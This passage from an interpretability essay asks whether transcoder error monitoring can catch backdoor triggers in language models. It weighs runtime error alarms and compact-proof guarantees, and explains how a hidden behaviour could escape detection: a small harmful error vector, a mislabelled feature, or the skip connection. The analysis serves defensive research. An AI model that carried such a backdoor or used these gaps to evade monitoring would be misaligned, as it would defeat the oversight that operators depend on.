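One reply is that operators don't have to rely on the average error. They can run the original layer and the transcoder side by side while the model is in use and compute e(x) exactly on every token. In the example, the squared error on the trigger is ten times the usual size, so an alarm could stop the model or alert a human. Error nodes already give researchers a similar warning on single prompts, as with the scrambled malware request.

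The alarm could also adjust for tokens that are always reconstructed poorly. Engels and colleagues found that the size of an SAE's error can largely be predicted from the activation, so an error much larger than predicted would be more suspicious than one that is merely large. No one seems to have tested such an alarm with transcoders.

An alarm based on the size of the error would miss some cases, because a harmful error can be small. Suppose the hidden behaviour depends on a small vector that raises the squared error on the trigger from 10% to 11% of the variance. The error probably varies by more than that between ordinary tokens. An alarm set to go off on the 1% of tokens with the largest error would go off 10,000 times per million tokens and might still miss the trigger. The operator could instead check how much the model's predictions change when e(x) is removed. This comes closer to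 measuring harm, but it requires a second run of the model. If the behaviour were spread over many layers, removing the error in one of them might change very little.

There may also be no unusual error to detect. A feature labelled "Polish surnames" might also be active on the trigger phrase and write the harmful vector correctly, or the skip connection might carry that vector. In both cases the transcoder matches the layer, but people misinterpret the transcoder.

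An alarm also works only after the model has received the prompt. It may be a valuable safeguard, but showing that nothing unexplained has happened so far is weaker than showing that the model can't behave in a particular way.

#### What a guarantee would need

A guarantee would need a limit on the error for every possible input. One line of research, called compact proofs, tries to derive such limits from explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, in which a program takes a model and an explanation of it and returns a level of performance the model is certain to reach. A better explanation should give a higher guaranteed level and a shorter proof.

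*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used mechanistic explanations to prove bounds on the performance of small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. These transformers had one attention layer and no MLP layer, so they were much simpler than language models. The main obstacle was that small errors accumulated and had no structure that a proof could use. A transcoder's error term may have the same problem.

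Suppose 30 layers each have an error of up to 0.1 in a direction that matters. If the errors are independent, they will mostly cancel, and the total will usually be no more than about 0.1 × √30, or 0.55. A proof that assumes only the 0.1 limit on each error has to allow for a total of 30 × 0.1, or 3. The paper suggests using guarantees about typical cases instead, which should be easier to obtain but would not cover a rare trigger.
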